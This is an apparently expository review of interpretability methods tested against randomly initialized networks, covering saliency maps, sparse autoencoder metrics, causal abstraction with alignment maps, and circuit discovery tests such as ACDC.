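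*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) responds differently to the original findings. It treats methods such as LRP as sending weight along many routes from the output back to the pixels. The map shows only where the routes end, so two networks could use different routes and still produce similar maps. The researchers compared the routes directly, using a distance that is 0 when two networks distribute weight over the routes identically and 1 when they share no routes.

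During cascading randomization, this distance rose sharply at the first randomized layer and then stayed close to its level for fully random networks. But for one image classifier, maps from a standard version of LRP still had a rank correlation with the originals of 0.454 in absolute value after full randomization. The method's calculation depended on the weights, but much of that dependence was lost when the calculation was reduced to a map. This helps locate the problem but doesn't help people who see only the map, and the researchers accept that the map still fails.

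### How to run the test

The images should be ones for which the correct map differs between the two networks. A good choice is to put two objects in each image and train each network to identify a different one, because both networks can be accurate and the correct maps are known. With only ordinary photographs, researchers who see similar maps can't tell whether the method ignores the network or both maps are correct.

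When comparing a trained network with a random one, researchers should randomize every layer and check that the output has changed. They should also make several random copies and report how similar the saliency maps are, both with and without the signs of their values.

Researchers can check whether the similarity measure gives noisy maps better results by comparing maps from the same network for nearly identical copies of an image. These maps should be similar. The table shows invented correlations for the clean and noisy maps from the earlier example.

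| Map | Same network, nearly identical images | Trained and random network, same image | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| With added noise | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pure noise | 0.00 | 0.00 | Undefined |
| Edge detector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dividing the second correlation by the first removes the noisy method's false advantage. Psychologists use a similar correction when unreliable tests make a correlation look too small. The correction works only if the noise changes between nearly identical images while the correct map stays the same. Pure noise fails the test because its maps don't agree even for the same network, while the edge detector fails because its maps agree across all networks. Researchers should include both as controls, since a version of the test that passes either one is not working.

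A method passes if its maps of the same network are clearly more similar to each other than its maps of networks that should differ. A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean a better method, because researchers seldom know how much the correct map should change.

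## Sparse autoencoders on trained and random transformers

Unlike saliency maps, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have several numerical scores that researchers can compare directly. Heap and colleagues found that most of these scores were similar for trained language models and random ones. Korznikov and colleagues later kept the trained language model and put random values into the SAE instead.

### The SAE objective

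An SAE converts a layer's activations x on one token into a much longer list z, with one number per latent, and then rebuilds the activations from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc determine which inputs activate each latent, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of the decoder weights W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. The b terms are constants. The standard training loss is

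loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, Σ|zᵢ| is the total activity of the latents, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that activity. Heap and colleagues mainly used SAEs without the penalty, which keep the 32 most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero. Their SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension of the activations, or 262,144 for the largest model.

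The usual measure of reconstruction quality is

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

Neither the loss nor the explained variance depends on what the language model predicts.

### Fuzzing step by step

Heap and colleagues mostly used a form of auto-interpretability scoring called fuzzing. For each latent, it works as follows:

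1. Run a large collection of text through the language model and the SAE, and record where the latent is active.
2. Show another language model the passages where the latent is most active, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Mark some tokens in a set of passages. In some passages, mark tokens that activate the latent, and in others, mark tokens that don't.
4. Give a language model the explanation and ask which passages have the right tokens marked.
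5. Calculate the AUROC, which is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. This AUROC compares passages for one latent, whereas the separation AUC compares networks. Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, using a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write the explanations and judge the passages. They got similar results with another task, called detection, in which the judge sees unmarked passages and decides whether each contains any token that activates the latent.

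### The results on Pythia

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained network with the same network at initialization and with two copies whose weights they had randomized, one of which kept the trained embeddings. The control was the trained network with noise in place of its embeddings.

| System | Fuzzing AUROC | Reconstruction | Token entropy |
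|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above guessing | Error falls in later layers | Rises in later layers |
| Weights at initialization | Close to trained, especially in large models | Broadly similar to trained | Usually lower than trained |
| Redrawn weights | Close to trained, especially in large models | Closer to trained than the initial weights are | Usually lower than trained |
| Noise inputs | Near guessing | Often much worse, and error grows in later layers | High in every layer |

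In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, random networks scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two models and got similar results.

Fuzzing also failed to distinguish some good SAEs from bad ones. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only 2 latents per dimension and 4 active at a time explained clearly less variance than the full-sized SAEs but had similar fuzzing scores. Severely undertrained SAEs did score lower. Those trained on just a million tokens had slightly lower scores in the earliest layers and much lower scores in later ones.

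The results don't show that trained and random networks score exactly the same. Heap and colleagues report no equivalence test, and they repeated the comparison with several seeds only on Pythia-70M. If the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.15 across latents, two averages of 100 latents each could differ by about 0.04 by chance, so a real gap of 0.02 could easily go unnoticed. Even a gap that small would mean that most of a trained network's margin over guessing doesn't come from its training.

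### Why loss recovered has no meaning for a random network

Loss recovered measures how much of a language model's performance survives the SAE's reconstruction:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the model's ordinary loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. If these losses are 2.5, 2.9 and 10.5, the SAE recovers 1 − 0.4/8 = 95% of the loss.

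A random network has almost no predictive performance for an SAE to recover. A model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of about 10.8, and a random network's loss is about that high or higher whatever its activations are. If L is 10.85, L_SAE is 10.84 and L_zero is 10.83, the formula gives 50%. Raising L_SAE to 10.86 changes the result to 150%. A random network's score therefore depends on tiny differences between three equally useless sets of predictions, so we can't judge the SAE by whether the score separates trained networks from random ones.

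### Latents that respond to more than one word

Token entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activity spreads over tokens, did distinguish trained transformers from random ones. It rose with depth in the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones, whose latents did not become more complex in later layers.

In Pythia-6.9B with its weights at initialization, one latent in layer 12 was active on the token "trainers". The passages that activated it most strongly were about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes, so it responded to the word regardless of its meaning. Latents from a version of the model with redrawn weights were active on "small", "tasks" and "lat", which appeared in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. In the trained network, by contrast, a latent in layer 8 was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about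 economic development.

High entropy doesn't guarantee a sensible concept, even in a trained network. One latent in layer 12 of the trained model was active on "JDK", on parts of a file path and on an unreadable symbol. Its explanation was a long list of punctuation and grammatical elements.

Heap and colleagues therefore compared each latent's entropy (how widely its activity spreads) with its fuzzing score (how well its explanation predicts that activity). In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse fuzzing scores. The trained network also had latents with high entropy and good fuzzing scores. An average over all latents hides this difference, because easy single-token latents can make up for the lack of such latents in a random network.

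### Does a random network preserve structure or create it?

Random layers may preserve sparse structure from the text or create it themselves. Heap and colleagues looked for evidence of both in small experiments.

The simplest example represented three causes in two dimensions. Each cause was usually weak but occasionally very strong, so the data formed arms pointing in three directions. After the data passed through a random two-layer network, the arms remained and fewer points lay between them, so the network had apparently sharpened the structure as well as preserving it.

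They then tried real word vectors from GloVe, an older method that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. SAEs needed somewhat less activity to reconstruct these vectors than to reconstruct Gaussian noise, but the advantage was smaller than for toy data built from sparse causes. Passing either the word vectors or the noise through a random network made them easier to reconstruct sparsely, which supports the idea that random networks create some of the structure.

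Created structure could explain good reconstruction, but probably not good fuzzing scores on its own. The noise control scored near chance on fuzzing, so good scores also seem to require each token to have a consistent vector that survives the random layers.

Heap and colleagues expected noise to become easier to reconstruct as it passed through the layers, but reconstruction error in the control tended to grow. This result also fits poorly with the idea that layers create sparse structure. However, the control used trained layers, so it doesn't directly test what random layers do. Passing noise through random layers of a full-sized model would be a better test.

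### Earlier comparisons that came out differently

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that found clearer differences. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and on a copy with the entries of each weight matrix shuffled. Heap and colleagues cite this as a case where auto-interpretability scores separated the two networks well. However, according to the appendix, the median score was higher for the shuffled network.

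Bricken and colleagues found that the shuffled network's latents fell into two clusters. One contained single-token latents, which were more common than in the trained network and responded more exclusively to their token. The other contained latents that were active on unrelated things and scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. The trained network's multi-token latents scored higher.

Because of this mixture, the trained network can have a lower average score than the shuffled one even if its multi-token latents are much better explained. As a hypothetical example, suppose 70% of the shuffled network's latents are single-token ones that score 0.80 and the rest score 0.20, for an average of 0.62. If 30% of the trained network's latents are single-token ones that score 0.75 and the rest score 0.50, its average is about 0.58.

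Human ratings did favor the trained network, but part of that advantage came from the scoring scheme. Three of the 14 available points depended on whether a latent's effects on the model's output fitted its interpretation, and a latent in a network with random output weights is unlikely to get those points.

Bricken and colleagues also scored these effects separately. They gave the language model Claude the explanation of a latent and asked which tokens would plausibly come next after the latent was active. Median accuracy was 0.74 for latents from the trained network and 0.50, or chance, for latents from the shuffled one. Random output weights almost guarantee a chance score, so this known-groups test is easy to pass. Comparing latents with single neurons in the trained network is more informative, and the neurons scored only 0.53.

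The other study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), used board games. It checked whether SAE latents tracked facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on F3. SAEs trained on chess-playing transformers captured much more of this information than SAEs trained on transformers with random weights.

Heap and colleagues suggest that model size and data could explain why these results differ from theirs. Size isn't needed to explain the one-layer result, since the shuffled network already had the higher median there. Size does seem to matter within the Pythia family, possibly because the larger models had larger SAEs. The smallest model's SAEs had 32,768 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while the largest model's had about five latents per vocabulary token. But on Pythia-160M, raising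 the number of latents from about 12,000 to 98,000 didn't change how the trained and random networks ranked, which counts against this explanation.

The difference in data is more convincing. Most words are rare and carry meaning by themselves, so a latent for "serendipitous" is sparse and easy to explain. A chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, and it depends on the positions of several pieces, which the network has to work out from all the previous moves.

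The two studies also used different metrics. Under fuzzing, any explanation that predicts a latent's activity counts, including "the word tasks", while the chess researchers chose in advance which facts to look for. Because both the data and the metric changed, we can't tell from the chess result which one mattered. A useful test on text would check whether latents in trained and random networks track preselected facts that no single token reveals, such as whether the current word is inside a quotation.

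### Putting random values in the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three partly random versions:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at a random value, but the encoder learns when to activate it.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
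- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They added the soft-frozen version after noticing that most of an SAE's improvement came early. After 5% of training, one SAE already had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started.

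The comparison used two metrics besides auto-interpretability. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. Causal editing copies latent values between inputs to change one fact without changing others. For example, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

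These are the results for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that partly random SAEs match fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Neither matched the trained SAE on everything, because the frozen decoder did badly at editing and the soft-frozen one did worse at probing.

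The metrics detected a difference in most cases. Across two SAE designs, three layers and five random versions, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The small size of some gaps is a more serious problem. In sparse probing, where guessing gets 0.50, the SAE with a frozen decoder achieved about 87% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing.

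Some of these gaps are close to the noise in the metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one SAE five times with different seeds, using the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The smallest reliable difference between two single runs was 0.016 for auto-interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent. By that standard, a gap of 0.03 is large enough to trust for auto-interpretability but not for sparse probing. These thresholds don't account for differences between SAEs trained from different seeds, so they are probably too low for comparing SAE designs.

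The causal editing scores need a different baseline, about 0.5. An edit that does nothing should get about 0 for changing the target and about 1 for preserving everything else, and the score is the average of the two. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than doing nothing, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is a real success. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE on Llama had failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.50, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. Trained and random SAEs get similar scores in those layers mainly because none of them can edit much.

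### How much can a frozen SAE still learn?

An obvious objection is that these SAEs are only partly random, and the parts that are free to learn may be enough to earn the scores. The objection is strongest for the soft-frozen decoder. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f any direction at right angles to it. The latent can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with r but also has a similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align much more closely with a useful direction than a random direction typically would.

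Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 latents can reach a given feature's direction. This calculation only covers exact matches, so it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which could be enough for a successful edit.

They also tried tighter limits. With a required similarity of 0.95, the soft-frozen SAE still scored 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing. This partly answers the objection, since a latent can then have a similarity of only about 0.31 with a new direction at right angles to its start. But freezing the directions completely, from the same kind of random start, lowered the editing score to 0.56 and the explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43, so small movements of the decoder evidently contribute substantially to both.

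The trained encoder is a bigger problem for the other two metrics, auto-interpretability and sparse probing, because both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. With the decoder frozen, the encoder can still learn useful patterns of activity, so high scores on these metrics are not very surprising. The frozen encoder is a better null model for them, and it did worse on both. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, while the average for the fully trained SAE was 0.90.

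Its probing accuracy of 0.64 is still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will happen to match a concept, and probing selects the best match. Also, because the language model was trained, even a random combination of its activations can carry information about sentiment or topic.

Another objection is that SAEs may represent concepts with groups of latents instead of single ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with five latents. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the best random version was 3% to 8%, which they consider too small to support the objection. They also argue that if only groups have meaning, researchers shouldn't label or edit single latents, which are the main uses of SAEs.

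Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three random versions alongside it, use several seeds where possible and report the gap for each metric separately. This is sensible, provided they test each metric against a version that freezes the part the metric depends on.

### Newer metrics

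Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, proposed checking whether a latent reappears after retraining the SAE from a different seed. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent there. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

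About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Latents from the random network could still get high detection scores, so stability showed a difference that auto-interpretability might not show.

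Stable latents also seem to be more useful within the trained network. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

The low stability on the random network is a little surprising if its latents mostly respond to single tokens, because every SAE is trained on the same tokens. The reason may be that 16,384 latents are too few for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so different SAEs may cover different tokens. The comparison also used a freshly initialized network, so a difference in weight size between the two networks may have contributed to the gap.

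Stability alone does not measure quality. SAEs trained with the activity penalty had up to 81% stable latents, but their explained variance was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the main design. An SAE could also get a perfect stability score without learning any directions. Every latent would reappear if researchers froze the decoder at the same random values in every run, though almost none would if they used different random values each time.

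Comparing SAEs saved at different points in training is a less extreme test than comparing trained and random ones. Chanin trained four SAEs with quite different designs and scored each at 28 checkpoints. Scores on two metrics from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, got worse as training continued. Both metrics measure how removing selected latents affects a set of probes, and with 500 latents removed, they ranked less-trained SAEs above more-trained ones. A version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 distinguished the four designs well.

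Chanin then compared four versions of a single design, each trained from three seeds. This comparison is closer to the choice SAE developers usually face. Only 7 of 34 metrics differed between the versions by clearly more than chance, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

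## Circuits and causal explanations found in random networks

Probes and SAEs read a network's activations without changing them, so a high score doesn't show that the network uses what they find. Circuit discovery and causal abstraction change the activations and check what happens to the output. That should make them less likely to give a high score to a random network, which can't do the task. In practice, whether they are depends on how much freedom the method has in choosing what to change.

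### Interchange interventions and alignment maps

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then answers "yes" if both checks gave the same result. The paper pairs the algorithm with a toy network that solves the same task. In the network's first layer, two units are both 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1. Another two units do the same for the last two inputs. The proposed explanation is that the first pair of units holds the result of the first check.

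An interchange intervention tests this. The experimenter runs the network on 0, 0, 1, 1, where both pairs are equal and the answer is "yes". The experimenter then runs it on 1, 0, 1, 1, copies the first pair of units and pastes them into the first run. According to the algorithm, the answer should now be "no", because only one pair still counts as equal. The toy network's answer changes as predicted.

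Real networks rarely store each value in its own neurons. Suppose a network uses two quantities, u and v, but its two neurons hold u + v and u − v. In the first run u is 1 and v is 0, so the neurons are (1, 1). In the second run u is 0 and v is 1, so they are (1, −1). Copying the first neuron from the second run into the first changes nothing, and copying the second neuron replaces both u and v. To copy only u, a researcher has to convert the neuron values to u and v, replace u, and convert back, which gives (0, 0).

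This conversion is an alignment map, usually written φ. It has to be invertible, so that the researcher can get back to the neurons:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some entries copied from φ(h_source))

Here h is the activations in the first run, h_source is the activations in the second, and h′ is the activations the network continues with. Researchers don't know φ in advance, so they train it with distributed alignment search, which adjusts φ to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. They then calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new swaps. But φ can also learn the algorithm itself during training, much as a flexible probe can memorize random tags.

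### Flexible maps fit almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as texts and digital images do.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information.
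- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that φ can compute any intermediate value of the algorithm from any layer, because the input is still recoverable there. The third means that φ⁻¹ can always find activations that make the later layers produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The map can then carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to preserve the input and output the answer.

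Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in principle for language models with large vocabularies. The theorem also shows only that a perfect map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting.

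The fifth assumption matters most here, because a random network normally fails the task and so falls outside the theorem. The theorem shows that IIA with unrestricted maps can't distinguish between two algorithms for the same trained network. Experiments have to test whether IIA can distinguish trained networks from random ones.

Sutter and colleagues first used a harder version of the equality task, with four groups of four numbers instead of four single digits. Their nonlinear map was itself a small neural network that could run in reverse. On a randomly initialized network, the most complex version of this map reached an IIA of over 80% on a question with only two possible answers. That figure is the best of five runs, so it doesn't show how well the map typically does.

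Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the second sentence repeats the first name or the second. They swapped activations in the middle layer and found that, with nonlinear maps, IIA was perfect or nearly perfect for randomly initialized models of every size. After training, only the two larger models could do the task, and the two smaller ones had lower IIA than their random versions.

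A random transformer's activations still encode the names and their order, for the same reasons that probes work on random networks. The map can decode the order and then search for activations that push the model toward the other name. Its high score is therefore evidence about the map and provides almost no evidence about how the model handles names.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

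With linear maps, which in these experiments can only rotate or reflect the activations, IIA on the 410-million-parameter model followed the model's accuracy fairly closely. The model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, and linear maps came close to a perfect score only once training was complete. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Whether IIA passes the known-groups test therefore depends on which maps are allowed.

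Restricting the maps to linear ones makes a low score ambiguous. On the equality task, IIA with linear maps fell substantially in the network's third layer, but nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers. The network may have finished its separate comparisons by the third layer, with the nonlinear map computing them again, or the comparisons may still be there in a form that linear maps can't reach. IIA alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

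A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which is sometimes wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, store some information nonlinearly. The restriction also doesn't completely remove the problem. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task, so a comparison with random networks is still necessary.

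Reporting IIA for maps of several sizes, on both the trained network and random ones, would help. In the 410-million-parameter model, maps with one or two layers also reached a perfect score, but only later in training. The map size a network needs may therefore be more informative than any single map's score, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh size against accuracy.

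They also tried maps on sentences with names that weren't in the maps' training data, and IIA was low. Testing on new names would be a good known-groups test if maps for trained networks passed and maps for random networks didn't. If both fail, the test only shows that the maps learned particular names.

Philosophers have debated a version of this problem for decades. According to Geiger and colleagues, an early theory held that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's states. Critics replied that the theory becomes trivial if the states can be matched too freely, and many philosophers concluded that it needed stricter conditions. Geiger and colleagues think the most useful way to study such conditions is to ask whether an explanation generalizes and predicts.

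### Counting every explanation of a small network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score, even when there is no alignment map to train. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

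They first looked for circuits by testing every combination of neurons and connections as a standalone network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. Next they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could implement it. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

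As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers of interpretations and placements, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

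These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the output gate. One has "not P" and the other "Q and not P", where P and Q are the two neurons feeding the gate. The gates disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which no input to the network produces under these interpretations. Many of the other explanations conflict, for instance by placing the same step in different neurons.

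Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind several explanations that work equally well. But a researcher who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses needs a metric that scores the right explanation higher than the wrong ones, and here a perfect circuit score or a perfect IIA doesn't show that an explanation is the right one.

Méloux and colleagues mention only briefly that some random networks compute a logic gate without training, and that these networks also have multiple explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this among the cases where researchers find explanations in random networks. This case is weaker than the random Pythia models, because a random network that computes a gate does contain something to explain. The result shows that the ambiguity between explanations isn't a product of training.

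### Why faithfulness can't choose between two pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the toy network from the discussion of null models to show how this ambiguity arises. Nodes A and B each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. A circuit can include A, B, both or neither, so there are four possible circuits. Running a circuit means setting every node outside it to 0.

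| Model | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary faithfulness score uses only the two columns without forcing. Three circuits match the full network on both, so all three get a perfect score. Only the empty circuit makes mistakes, and its error rate equals how often X is 1.

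Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't break the tie, because A alone and B alone are the same size. The two nodes also do exactly the same thing, so any rule that chose one over the other would have to depend on something arbitrary, such as its name.

The last two columns distinguish the circuits. The circuit with only B ignores A, so when A is forced to 1 it still outputs 0, while the full network outputs 1. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when B is forced to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network everywhere. Forcing A to 1 is an interchange intervention, because it is the same as copying A's value from a run where X is 1. IIA can therefore distinguish circuits that ordinary faithfulness can't.

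Adding interventions can never increase the number of circuits that fit perfectly, so in principle it is always worth doing, but it is hard to know which interventions to add. Choosing them is easy in the example because someone designed the two pathways. In a large network, a backup pathway might become active only for some inputs, and a researcher who doesn't know about it has no obvious way to choose an intervention that would reveal it.

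### Testing known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for a circuit into five statistical tests:

| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the full network on 40% to 60% of examples | The data don't contradict the null |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network's performance is unrelated to the full network's | The data don't contradict the null |
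| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing most randomly added ones | The data don't contradict the null for any connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | The data contradict the null |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | The data contradict the null |

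They applied the first three tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers that researchers had compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained language models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, as in the "Dursley" example, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The indirect object identification circuit identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

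| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which is encouraging, but there are only two of them. Shi and colleagues had no set of circuits known to be wrong, so the results don't show how often a bad circuit would pass, and a circuit can pass these three tests simply for lack of data. The equivalence test also measures only how often the circuit does better, not by how much. A circuit that is slightly worse on every example therefore fails, while one that is slightly better on half and much worse on the rest passes.

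At least one set of failures looks justified, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

The other two tests compare a circuit with random circuits from the same network. Each comparison used 100 random circuits, so a circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass at the usual 0.05 threshold. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than those containing 30%. These are good results, especially for the two circuits that failed all three stricter tests, since a random circuit that large may well include most of the circuit being tested.

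In Shi and colleagues' test of partial necessity, removing the greater-than or indirect object circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This happened when they replaced the removed activations with ones from a similar prompt, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit by.

All of these random circuits come from a trained network, so they can't replace a comparison with random weights.

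### Circuit searches on reset networks

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced ACDC, a widely known algorithm for finding circuits. ACDC works backward from the output to the input. At each connection, it replaces the signal with one from an altered prompt, or with zero, and measures how far the predictions move from those of the full network. If the change is smaller than a set threshold, it permanently removes the connection.

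The researchers compared ACDC with two older methods adapted from other uses. Subnetwork probing uses training to learn which components to keep. Head importance scoring ranks the components and keeps the top ones. They ran all three methods on the induction task, using both a trained network and networks whose weights they had reset.

All three methods found circuits that fit significantly better in the trained network than in reset networks, so the fit depends on what the network has learned. But the two older methods also had some success on reset networks when they replaced missing signals with zeros, and subnetwork probing had some success there when it used signals from altered prompts instead. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

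One possible reason is that a search through many subnetworks can find one that does the task by chance. This explanation suits subnetwork probing better than head importance scoring, which has much less freedom to optimize its choice. Whatever the reason, the comparison distinguished the methods as well as the networks. A good fit from ACDC is better evidence of a real circuit than an equally good fit from a method that can also fit a reset network.

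### Whether the same circuit turns up again

A circuit is hard to trust if repeating the search produces a different one, even if it scores well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* surveys recent work, including studies from 2025, which found that circuits vary with minor experimental choices and often don't carry over to new settings. Shi and colleagues also report that circuits are not robust to changes in the experimental setup. ACDC's results depend heavily on which prompts supply the replacement signals, and in one case they depended on the order in which the algorithm visited the connections.

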